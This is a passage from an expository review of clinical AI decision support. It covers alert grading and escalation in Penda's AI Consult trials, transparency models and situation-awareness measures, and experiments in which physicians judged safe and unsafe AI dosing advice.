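The version from January 2025 runs by itself whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

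- Green is a tick and means no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for safety-critical concerns. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

An interruptive alert is hard to miss, but each false one wastes time and makes clinicians more likely to dismiss the next. A passive alert takes little time but is easy to overlook. Grading alerts lets a hospital use both kinds, as long as the grades are right. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This is one anecdote, but it shows that an alert graded as moderate can lead to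 the discovery of a serious condition.

Penda set the grades by giving the model examples. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because so much of the diagnosis depends on them. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

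Timing the alerts was also difficult. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Other checks ran too early. For a while, acknowledging one red alert made the program check whatever half-written note was open, which set off another red alert. Without the green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming. Penda eventually got the average response time below three seconds, and preferred a fast model to slower ones that reason better.

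Designers of an AI that detects deteriorating patients must similarly choose how early it should warn clinicians. An alert six hours before a collapse leaves time to act, but it relies on weaker signs and will more often be wrong. An alert at the moment of collapse is usually right, but it may tell clinicians nothing new because the monitor may already be sounding.

AI Consult's signal goes to the person typing, who also makes the decision, but hospital wards have to choose who receives an alert. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where the alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle". A nurse is more likely to be near the patient but usually can't prescribe, so the nurse needs a quick way to reach someone who can.

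For the septic patient with the unrecorded syringe change, a useful alert to the nurse might read: "Mean pressure 62, down 8 in three minutes. Was the norepinephrine interrupted? If not, call the resident to review the dose." It contains the finding, a question about the missing fact, and the next step. If the alert read only "high risk of deterioration", the resident would have to look for a cause, most likely in the same record that lacks the syringe change.

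Hospitals also have to plan for alerts that nobody answers. During the first weeks of Penda's rollout, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the system did not yet display red alerts reliably or track acknowledgements.

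At a minimum, the system should record whether an alert reached a screen and whether anyone responded. For urgent problems, it should also pass an unanswered alert to someone else. If each of three people has an 80% chance of answering in time, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%, but only if their reasons for not answering are unrelated. A cardiac arrest on the ward, for example, could keep all three at the same bed. Alerting all three at once is faster than going down a list, but each may assume that another is on the way. The hospital must also decide what the software does while it waits. For the septic patient, it could hold the current dose or make a small, reversible increase that the unit has approved in advance.

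### Did AI Consult help?

Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 physicians rated records from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their visits were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for clinicians without it.

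The alerts had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the software invisibly for a comparison group of clinicians. Both groups started at 35–40%. Penda then made the software more reliable, appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues, and sent each clinician a ranking of how often they left alerts unresolved. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Penda's changes overlapped, so it isn't clear how much the coaching contributed, but a carefully designed alert was evidently not enough by itself.

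The ranking could also have encouraged clinicians to write notes that satisfied the AI. Notes got longer in the AI group, and since the physicians rated only the records, they could have mistaken better writing for better care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

The colours were related to treatment errors but not to errors in the choice of tests. The raters found treatment errors in 68% of the visits whose last treatment check was red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. A clinician who took the green tick as an all-clear would have been wrong about a third of those plans by the raters' standards, so the tick could encourage errors of omission.

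In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, harmful prescribing errors and death. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

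Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

Failures were slightly more common with AI, although the odds ratio favours it. The odds ratio is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another contributed 90 and 585. If the clinics with more AI patients also had more failures for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjustment is sensible, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on it. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients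 in the AI group had treatment failures.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that AI Consult would halve the failure rate, which was optimistic for a program that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

A panel of physicians again judged the notes to be better with AI, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But the groups didn't differ in how often patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how often clinicians gave malaria drugs without a positive test.

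### A thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42, and neutral in the other 40. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases.

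The counts in the trial's flow diagram don't support reading the last figure as evidence that clinicians ignored good advice most of the time.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel: justified | Panel: unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |

About two-thirds of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. This group might include someone who stopped an unnecessary antibiotic but didn't order the suggested test. The clearest failures are the 214 alerts (21% of the total) that clinicians rejected outright without good reason, in the panel's view. The panel agreed with only 18 of the 232 rejections. If clinicians had been good at picking out bad advice, the panel should have agreed with many more.

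The panel might have judged the clinicians too harshly. It saw the AI's advice, which could have swayed its judgment as it sways a treating clinician's. It also worked from records, which may omit why a clinician departed from the advice. One Penda clinician complained in the earlier study's survey that injections triggered red alerts even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

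The 92% isn't comparable to the 14% in the sepsis-style example either. A deterioration alert is right only if the patient is deteriorating, whereas "record the temperature" can be safe and appropriate even if the patient would have recovered anyway. Njeri said she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Her team sees five or six patients an hour, so clinicians may not have time to use even good advice. False alarms can't be the main reason clinicians didn't fully follow these alerts, and making the advice shorter or easier to carry out would probably help more than making the model more accurate.

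### A traffic light for the AI's own advice

AI Consult's colours grade the clinician's work. A signal can also grade the AI's advice, to show the clinician when to be suspicious of it. Qazi's group found in their first trial that planted errors lowered physicians' scores. Their second trial, released as a preprint in 2026, tested this kind of signal.

Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues, which Qazi and colleagues describe in the trial's registry entry. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, meant to remind the physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for each case, based on the average confidence of three models (Claude Sonnet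 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in the recommendation. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

Qazi and colleagues found that the physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for such a simple measure, though the interval also includes small effects.

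The trial can't show which cue helped, because everyone in the treatment group got both. The general accuracy figure might have made physicians more careful with every recommendation, in which case a hospital could display the figure and skip the traffic light. To separate the two effects, a trial would need four groups: one with neither cue, one with each cue alone, and one with both. The main score also covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians caught more errors or made better use of sound advice.

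The traffic light may work less well on natural errors than on the planted ones, which the researchers wrote. A capable model has a good chance of noticing that someone has tampered with a recommendation. But when GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may be just as confident when asked to rate it, and the other two models may share the misconception. The light would then be orange or even green in the cases where the physician most needs a red one.

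### Emergencies

The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation, and the physicians in Qazi's study had about 75 minutes for six cases. In an emergency, a clinician may have to decide before the AI has enough information to give good advice.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI support in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners from six US health systems. The participants heard reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and they had to decide within 30 seconds of its end. For some cases they had no AI support. For others, a display summarised the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. For the rest, the same display added recommendations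 at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants decided more accurately with the summary and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), and took no longer. The summary alone had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). But the difference between the summary with recommendations and the summary alone could be due to chance, so the experiment didn't show that recommendations add anything to a summary.

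Some evidence also suggests that the recommendations weren't responsible for the whole gain. In 134 of 408 decisions, the participant had moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times. They were about as accurate with wrong recommendations as with right ones. Participants chose some of their final answers while the report was still playing. Of these, 64% were right in the condition with recommendations, compared with 55–56% in the other two, although the displays with and without recommendations were identical up to that point. Chance or differences between the cases may explain part of this.

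Mastrianni and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and speed in deciding when the AI should give its advice. In about half of the decisions, participants chose a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the vital signs, before the findings from the physical examination. A recommendation at that point could stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it would rest on the same incomplete information. A later recommendation would be more accurate, but by then many people have made up their minds. As one compromise, the researchers suggest that the AI estimate how likely a missing result, such as a brain scan, is to change its recommendation, and how long the result will take, so that the team can decide whether to wait.

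Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found it useful to stop and think when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was wrong. A surgeon found the disagreement "discomfiting" and didn't trust a system without knowing how its developers had trained it. A surgical resident worried about being afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. If these three worked on the same trauma team, one recommendation could lead the emergency physician to make a useful check, while the surgeon ignored it and the resident followed it too readily.

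## Does transparency improve clinicians' situation awareness?

When an AI hands a case to a clinician, the clinician has been following it less closely than the AI has. People who leave a task to a machine often have an outdated understanding of the task, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Transparency is a popular remedy, and it works in some experiments, though almost none of them involve medicine.

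Suppose an automatic controller holds a septic patient's mean arterial pressure at 66 mmHg. Over four hours she gets sicker, and the controller raises her norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute to keep the pressure there. A resident adjusting the pump by hand would have noticed that she kept needing more of the drug, but one who watches only the pressure sees a steady 66. When the controller reaches its limit of 0.30 and sounds an alarm, the resident has a minute or two to work out what has been happening for more than five hours.

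Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied how automation affects situation awareness, using a navigation task automated with an expert system. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was probably the shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone who watches a machine choose a dose may never look for the facts they would have needed to choose it themselves. Complacency, lapses in vigilance and changes in feedback can add to the problem.

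This suggests keeping the person involved. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels of automation, which other researchers had proposed for this purpose. The intensive care unit could require the resident to approve every increase above 0.15, which would mean more interruptions. Or it could rely on transparency, leaving the controller running and displaying "dose up 150% in four hours, limit reached in about 80 minutes," which works only if the resident reads the message.

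### What the AI could show about a dose

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposes a model of what an agent should tell the person working with it. By agents, the report means systems such as military robots and planning software. The model has three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). The first covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The third covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

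A display might look like this for the 78-year-old woman in septic shock, whose blood pressure fell because of an unrecorded syringe change. The predictions and the dose limit are invented.

| Level | What the resident would see |
|---|---|
| 1. What the AI is doing | Goal: mean pressure of at least 65. Now: 62. Proposal: raise norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.20. Waiting for approval. |
| 2. Why | Pressure fell by 8 in three minutes at an unchanged pump rate. Likely cause: worsening shock. Assumes an uninterrupted drug supply, which nobody has confirmed. Dose limit: 0.30. |
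| 3. What it expects | Mean pressure in ten minutes: 72 on the new dose (likely range 65 to 80), 58 on the old dose (likely range 50 to 66). |

Chen and colleagues note that people may not need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and the predicted outcome might be enough. For this patient, showing only those two would remove the assumption about the drug supply, the only entry that points to the mistake. The forecast would then make things worse, because a pressure of 72 looks like a good reason to approve the dose. The forecast's range covers uncertainty about how she will respond if her shock is worsening, but not the possibility that the AI has misread the cause.

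Chen and colleagues want people's trust in a system to match its reliability. The model isn't meant to increase trust, and they expect someone who learns that a system is unreliable to trust it less.

The model also mainly concerns awareness of the agent rather than the patient. A resident could correctly report the AI's goal, reasons and forecast without knowing that the nurse had changed the syringe. So an experiment that measures only awareness of the AI can find a large improvement that wouldn't have helped this patient.

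### Measuring awareness: SAGAT and SART

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation, ask participants about it, usually with the displays hidden, and compare the answers with what was really happening. In a simulation of the septic patient, they might ask what the pump rate is (perception), why the blood pressure fell (comprehension), and what the pressure will be in five minutes if nobody changes the dose (projection). The resident would probably get the first question right and the other two wrong.

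With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves. The short version asks how much the situation demanded of their attention (*D*), how much attention they could supply (*S*) and how well they understood what was going on (*U*), each on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is

U − (D − S).

SAGAT and SART can disagree because people don't know what they have missed. A resident who is sure that the shock is getting worse might rate their understanding at 6 and be wrong about the cause. SART also gives a display a lower score for being demanding. If a new panel raises understanding from 5 to 6 and demand from 4 to 6, while supply stays at 5, the SART score falls from 6 to 5. The resident understands more, and SAGAT might record an improvement.

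Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an experiment on missions combining a helicopter with drones, where SAGAT showed a benefit from transparency and SART didn't. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. I would give SAGAT more weight for clinical AI, because a clinician who is confident and wrong is the one most likely to approve a harmful dose. But SAGAT partly tests memory, and a resident doesn't need to memorise a pump rate that is always on the screen. It also requires a simulation, because a real patient's care can't be paused for its questions.

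### Seventeen experiments, none of them medical

The same review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were military, and the others concerned self-driving cars, civil defence, aviation, nuclear power and robotics. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness. Transparency improved it in some cases and made no detectable difference in others, and no experiment found that it reduced awareness.

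That's encouraging, but a study can also find no difference because it had too few participants. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and 12 studies used students or other non-experts. Some studies reported too few statistics for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

There is even less evidence for the kind of task that most resembles decision support. In six of the experiments, people responded to proposals from the automation, much as a doctor responds to a recommended dose. With more transparency, they were generally better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. But only one of the six experiments measured situation awareness, and it was the helicopter experiment in which SAGAT and SART gave conflicting results.

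Three experiments with licensed nuclear operators are more informative about design. In the second, operators rated their awareness higher when the automation told them what equipment had failed and why. Telling them only what had failed didn't have this effect. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate displays showed what it had done and was doing. The operators' grasp of the process didn't improve, and they detected fewer deviations in it than without the displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues think the operators may have been unable to follow both the plant and the agent, and that the extra displays drew their attention away.

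I find this the most worrying result for hospitals. Intensive care residents already have a patient, a monitor and several pumps to watch, and a separate screen about the AI would also compete for their attention. Showing the reason for a recommendation next to the blood pressure reading it refers to would probably be safer.

### Which information helps?

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes two military projects that show more detail isn't always better. In one, participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad. When the display included the robot's predictions as well as its main reason for acting, SAGAT-style questions showed that participants understood its reasoning better, and they were also better at predicting what it would do. Adding information about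 uncertainty brought no further gain. The questions were about the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants understood their surroundings better.

The other project used a program, RoboLeader, that recommended route changes for a convoy. When it gave a short reason, such as "dense fog ahead," participants were less complacent and chose better routes than when it gave none. When the program also showed that the fog report was an hour old, the benefit disappeared. The researchers think participants found the report's age ambiguous, as it doesn't show whether the fog is still there.

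Much of the data that clinical AI uses is old. A display might justify a recommendation with a four-hour-old lactate result (from a blood test that can indicate poor circulation). The display should show the result's age and explain why it matters, for example that the patient has received two litres of fluid since the test and that repeating it could change the advice.

The timing of information can also matter. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) ran two experiments with a simulated aid for avoiding ship collisions. They measured whether people followed the aid and how well they steered, but not their situation awareness. In an earlier study, students followed 71% of the aid's advice, although it was right 87% of the time. They were especially reluctant to follow advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule of turning right and passing behind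 the other ship.

Before the first experiment, the researchers explained to 72 students which factors the aid considered, including that rule. The students followed the advice more often and performed better than in the earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to take the rule into account, so the students may have been responding to more conventional advice rather than to the explanation. In the second experiment, half of the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, but this brought no benefit.

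So the comparison slightly favours explaining the system in advance, which also has a practical advantage. A resident who learned in training that the dosing program assumes an uninterrupted infusion has nothing extra to read at two in the morning, but does have to remember the assumption, perhaps months later.

Pharmer and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which pooled experiments on transparency in different kinds of automation. It found that transparency increased situation awareness, with a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. It also made people depend more on the automation.

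Professionals may respond differently from students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and cites this as support for showing operators a system's reasoning. Navigators are a better stand-in for doctors than undergraduates are, because they know their field well enough to notice odd reasoning.

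### A self-driving car that explains itself

The most detailed recent test with SAGAT comes from self-driving cars. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified a car's planning software to choose its path using a short list of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist." A dashboard showed the safety driver the probability the software assigned to each concept.

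On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The explanation was wrong about the road, but it gave the driver accurate information about the software, which the driver needed.

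Another test is closer to the problem of an AI that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this after a while and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planning software had no data on cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had been stopping the car, so anyone who judged the software only by its results would have thought it was working.

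Kenny and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 100 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the concepts, while the other saw data about the car's movement so that both had something to read. The researchers paused the recordings and asked participants what information the car was using, why it acted as it did, and what it would do if something changed.

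| Question, for surprising events | Advantage of the group that saw the concepts, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what are the car's inputs? | 1.29 | 0.86 to 1.72 |
| Comprehension: why is it doing that? | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.41 |
| Projection: what would it do if...? | 0.61 | 0.20 to 1.01 |

For unsurprising events, there was no significant difference after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

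The perception result is the largest but probably the least impressive, because the display more or less contained the answer. Projection tests understanding better, and a gain of 0.61 standard deviations is still considerable. But all three questions were about the car, not the traffic, and the participants were watching videos with nothing else to do, while a driver or doctor would have less attention to spare.

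The difference between surprising and unsurprising events could matter a great deal in medicine. A car that stops for no visible reason makes people look for an explanation. The resident in the septic shock case has no such prompt. Falling pressure is common in septic shock and raising the vasopressor is a normal response, so the error looks like routine care. The cyclist test shows that a display can reveal a problem even when nothing surprising happens. But the driver needed repeated tests to become suspicious, and the resident has only a few minutes.

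### What anaesthesia and emergency medicine add

Visual Patient, an anaesthesia display developed at the University Hospital Zurich, turns the numbers on a monitor into an animated figure. The figure's chest moves with the patient's breathing, its body pulses with the heartbeat, and its skin changes colour when oxygen is low. In experiments, anaesthetists who saw a display for only a few seconds could report more vital signs from the figure than from a conventional monitor.

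This is good evidence that display design affects perception. But the figure doesn't include recommendations, so this evidence can't show what happens when clinicians see the reasoning behind one. For the septic patient, the figure would have made the low blood pressure obvious, but the resident already knew about it.

Emergency medicine instructors have used SAGAT to measure awareness in simulated trauma and resuscitation cases, pausing the exercise to ask about the patient's vital signs, likely injuries and next treatment. The technique can therefore be used with clinicians, but this work has mostly been about training and teamwork. It also raises the point that awareness can be spread across a team, which studies of a single driver or operator miss. The nurse who changed the syringe, for example, could have correctly answered the SAGAT question about the falling pressure, so someone on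 the unit already had the missing information.

Very few studies seem to have directly measured clinicians' situation awareness while an AI advises them. The trauma experiment with AI summaries and recommendations came fairly close, but it scored participants' decisions, not their understanding.

A better test would put clinicians in a simulation with an unrecorded syringe change. One group would see only the recommended dose, and a second would also see the three levels of information about it. A third would see the dose and an ordinary monitor that logged interruptions to the pump. The researchers would ask everyone about the patient and the AI, and score each set of answers separately. I suspect the second group would know the most about the AI and the third would know the most about the patient. If so, the hospital should spend money on improving its data before improving the AI's explanations.

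### Clutter, workload and dependence

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload because it gives people more to read, but most experiments haven't found this. In the 2022 review, only two experiments found an increase, and several found a reduction, perhaps because people no longer had to guess what the automation was doing. However, participants in these experiments typically had only one or two tasks and weren't interrupted by phone calls about other patients.

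Transparency can also slow decisions. The 2018 review describes two similar experiments in which people chose between plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles. In both experiments, people made the best decisions when they had the most information, but in the second they also took longer. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a chemotherapy order, but they might when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

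Greater dependence on the AI is harder to judge, because it can be good or bad. Transparency might raise both *r*, the chance that a clinician accepts right advice, and *w*, the chance of accepting wrong advice. In the earlier example, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the clinician who accepted 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice got 915 of 1,000 cases right. If transparency raises *r* to 98% and *w* to 50%, the clinician catches ten fewer AI errors but wrongly rejects 27 fewer good recommendations, and the total rises to 932. If *r* stays at 95% and *w* rises to 50%, the total falls to 905.

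*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of which is more likely. In the study, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 120 missions. They had advice from a program that was reliable 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. One version of the display showed the program's scores for each vehicle. A fuller version also showed how the program had adjusted those scores for hazards such as thunderstorms, so participants could see if it had left out a hazard.

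The fuller display made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload. With it, people no longer rejected good advice more often from the less reliable program than from the more reliable one. But it didn't stop them from accepting bad advice from the more reliable program. Gegoff and colleagues relate this to people checking a reliable system less, and transparency can't help people who have stopped reading the display.

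This is a serious limitation because clinical AI will increasingly resemble the more reliable program. The participants could also compare the program's list with a map that showed every hazard. The resident lacked that advantage because the syringe change wasn't on any screen. Even a resident who carefully checked the AI's reasoning against the record would have found that the two agreed.

In one experiment in the 2022 review, pilots checked a system's proposed landing sites less when the system was more transparent. The display might already have given them the information they needed, or a good explanation might have made them complacent. Knowing how often they missed a bad proposal would help distinguish these possibilities.

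### How much transparency do people want?

People ask for more transparency as the AI gets closer to deciding treatment. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, carers, students, software developers and other staff. In one, 27 participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need to accept an AI in each of five uses. The average rose from about 6.5 for a public information chatbot to above 7.7 for treatment recommendations. Tools that inform clinicians, sort patients and suggest diagnoses fell in between.

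An increase makes sense, but this one is only a little over one point, and individual ratings varied much more than that. The participants were volunteers at one hospital. Of the 29 people who answered an initial questionnaire, 13 had never heard of AI transparency, although 25 considered it important. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do barely changed the ratings.

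In an earlier workshop, participants' top priority was the ability to request human review of an automated decision, which 84% rated as essential. By comparison, 68% rated an account of the factors behind the decision as essential, and the same share said this of the AI's confidence. So when people ask for transparency, part of what they want is a person with authority over the decision. A hospital could not meet that demand with explanations alone, even excellent ones.

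Bjelogrlic and colleagues point out that these are stated preferences, not measurements of how people rely on an AI. The preferences are also hard to meet in emergencies, because people want the most transparency about treatment, where the clinician may have the least time to read. The hospital can cover the AI's general limitations in training and keep the full reasoning in the record for later review. At the bedside there may be room for only one line, which should state the assumption most likely to be wrong among those that someone present can check.

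## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can judge a particular piece of advice. An explanation helps them do this if clinicians who see it accept right advice more often without accepting wrong advice more often. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive would lead them to accept both more often.

Testing whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad requires both correct and incorrect advice, each shown with and without the explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice, so an explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept everything would have led to very accurate decisions.

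### Convincing and faithful are different things

Four kinds of explanation are common:

- Highlighted image regions are boxes or heatmaps that show which parts of a scan contributed most to the output.
- Feature weights rank the inputs by influence. For the septic patient, a program might list the fall in blood pressure first and her lactate result second.
- Similar cases are earlier patients, or a typical example image, that the model treats as close to this one.
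- Written reasons are an account in ordinary language, which a language model can produce for almost any answer.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Many models combine a huge number of values in ways that can't be described briefly, so developers often use a separate method to produce a simplified account, which can leave out what mattered. A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the output, but not which feature in that part was responsible. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates other text, so it can give a textbook justification that played no part in its answer.

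Developers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by changing an input and running the model again. Suppose a program lists a high lactate as its main reason for doubling the septic patient's norepinephrine to 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If it still recommends that dose when the developers enter a normal lactate, the reason is misleading. The resident usually can't run this test at the bedside and can only judge whether the reason sounds plausible.

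Plausible explanations are easy to produce. In a sepsis simulation in London, researchers made up the explanations for an AI that didn't exist, and physicians rated the usefulness of those explanations at an average of 3.2 out of 4.

### Where physicians look when the advice is dangerous

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes that simulation. Intensive care physicians worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed intravenous fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians could change their prescriptions. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its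 doses automatically.

The AI's advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. Unsafe meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a very large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when its advice was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. For comparison, the 78-year-old woman is receiving 0.10. There are no agreed right doses, but doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

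The four explanations covered:

- how much better the AI rated its own doses than the alternatives;
- how it expected the change in dose to affect the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five inputs that had influenced it most;
- the three most influential examples from its training data.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report the decisions of all 38 physicians, but the eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of them. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

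| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Physicians wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average shift in vasopressor dose after seeing the advice (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mean fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Mean fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

The physicians would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues also give a more favourable figure of 92% stopped, which counts recommendations as stopped if the physician asked for a senior opinion. That figure isn't comparable with the 29% for safe advice, which excludes those requests.

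By the veto formula, physicians who stopped advice at these rates would improve on the AI only if its advice was right less than about 74% of the time. However, safe advice isn't always the best advice, and a large overdose is much worse than a needless stop.

Unsafe advice also shifted physicians' vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08, although most of the physicians would have stopped the AI. Those it influenced most tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, which is reassuring if a senior doctor is available.

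The extra attention to unsafe advice went almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter, but with only 19 physicians, this could be a real increase or chance. The physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. They had already chosen a dose, so they may have noticed that the AI's was far from their own. If so, that would be a good reason to have clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice, though doing so wouldn't catch a wrong dose that looks ordinary, such as 0.20 for the septic patient.

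The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because every physician saw them. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller experiment would have compared good, poor and absent explanations for both kinds of advice.

### Two earlier trials with wrong advice

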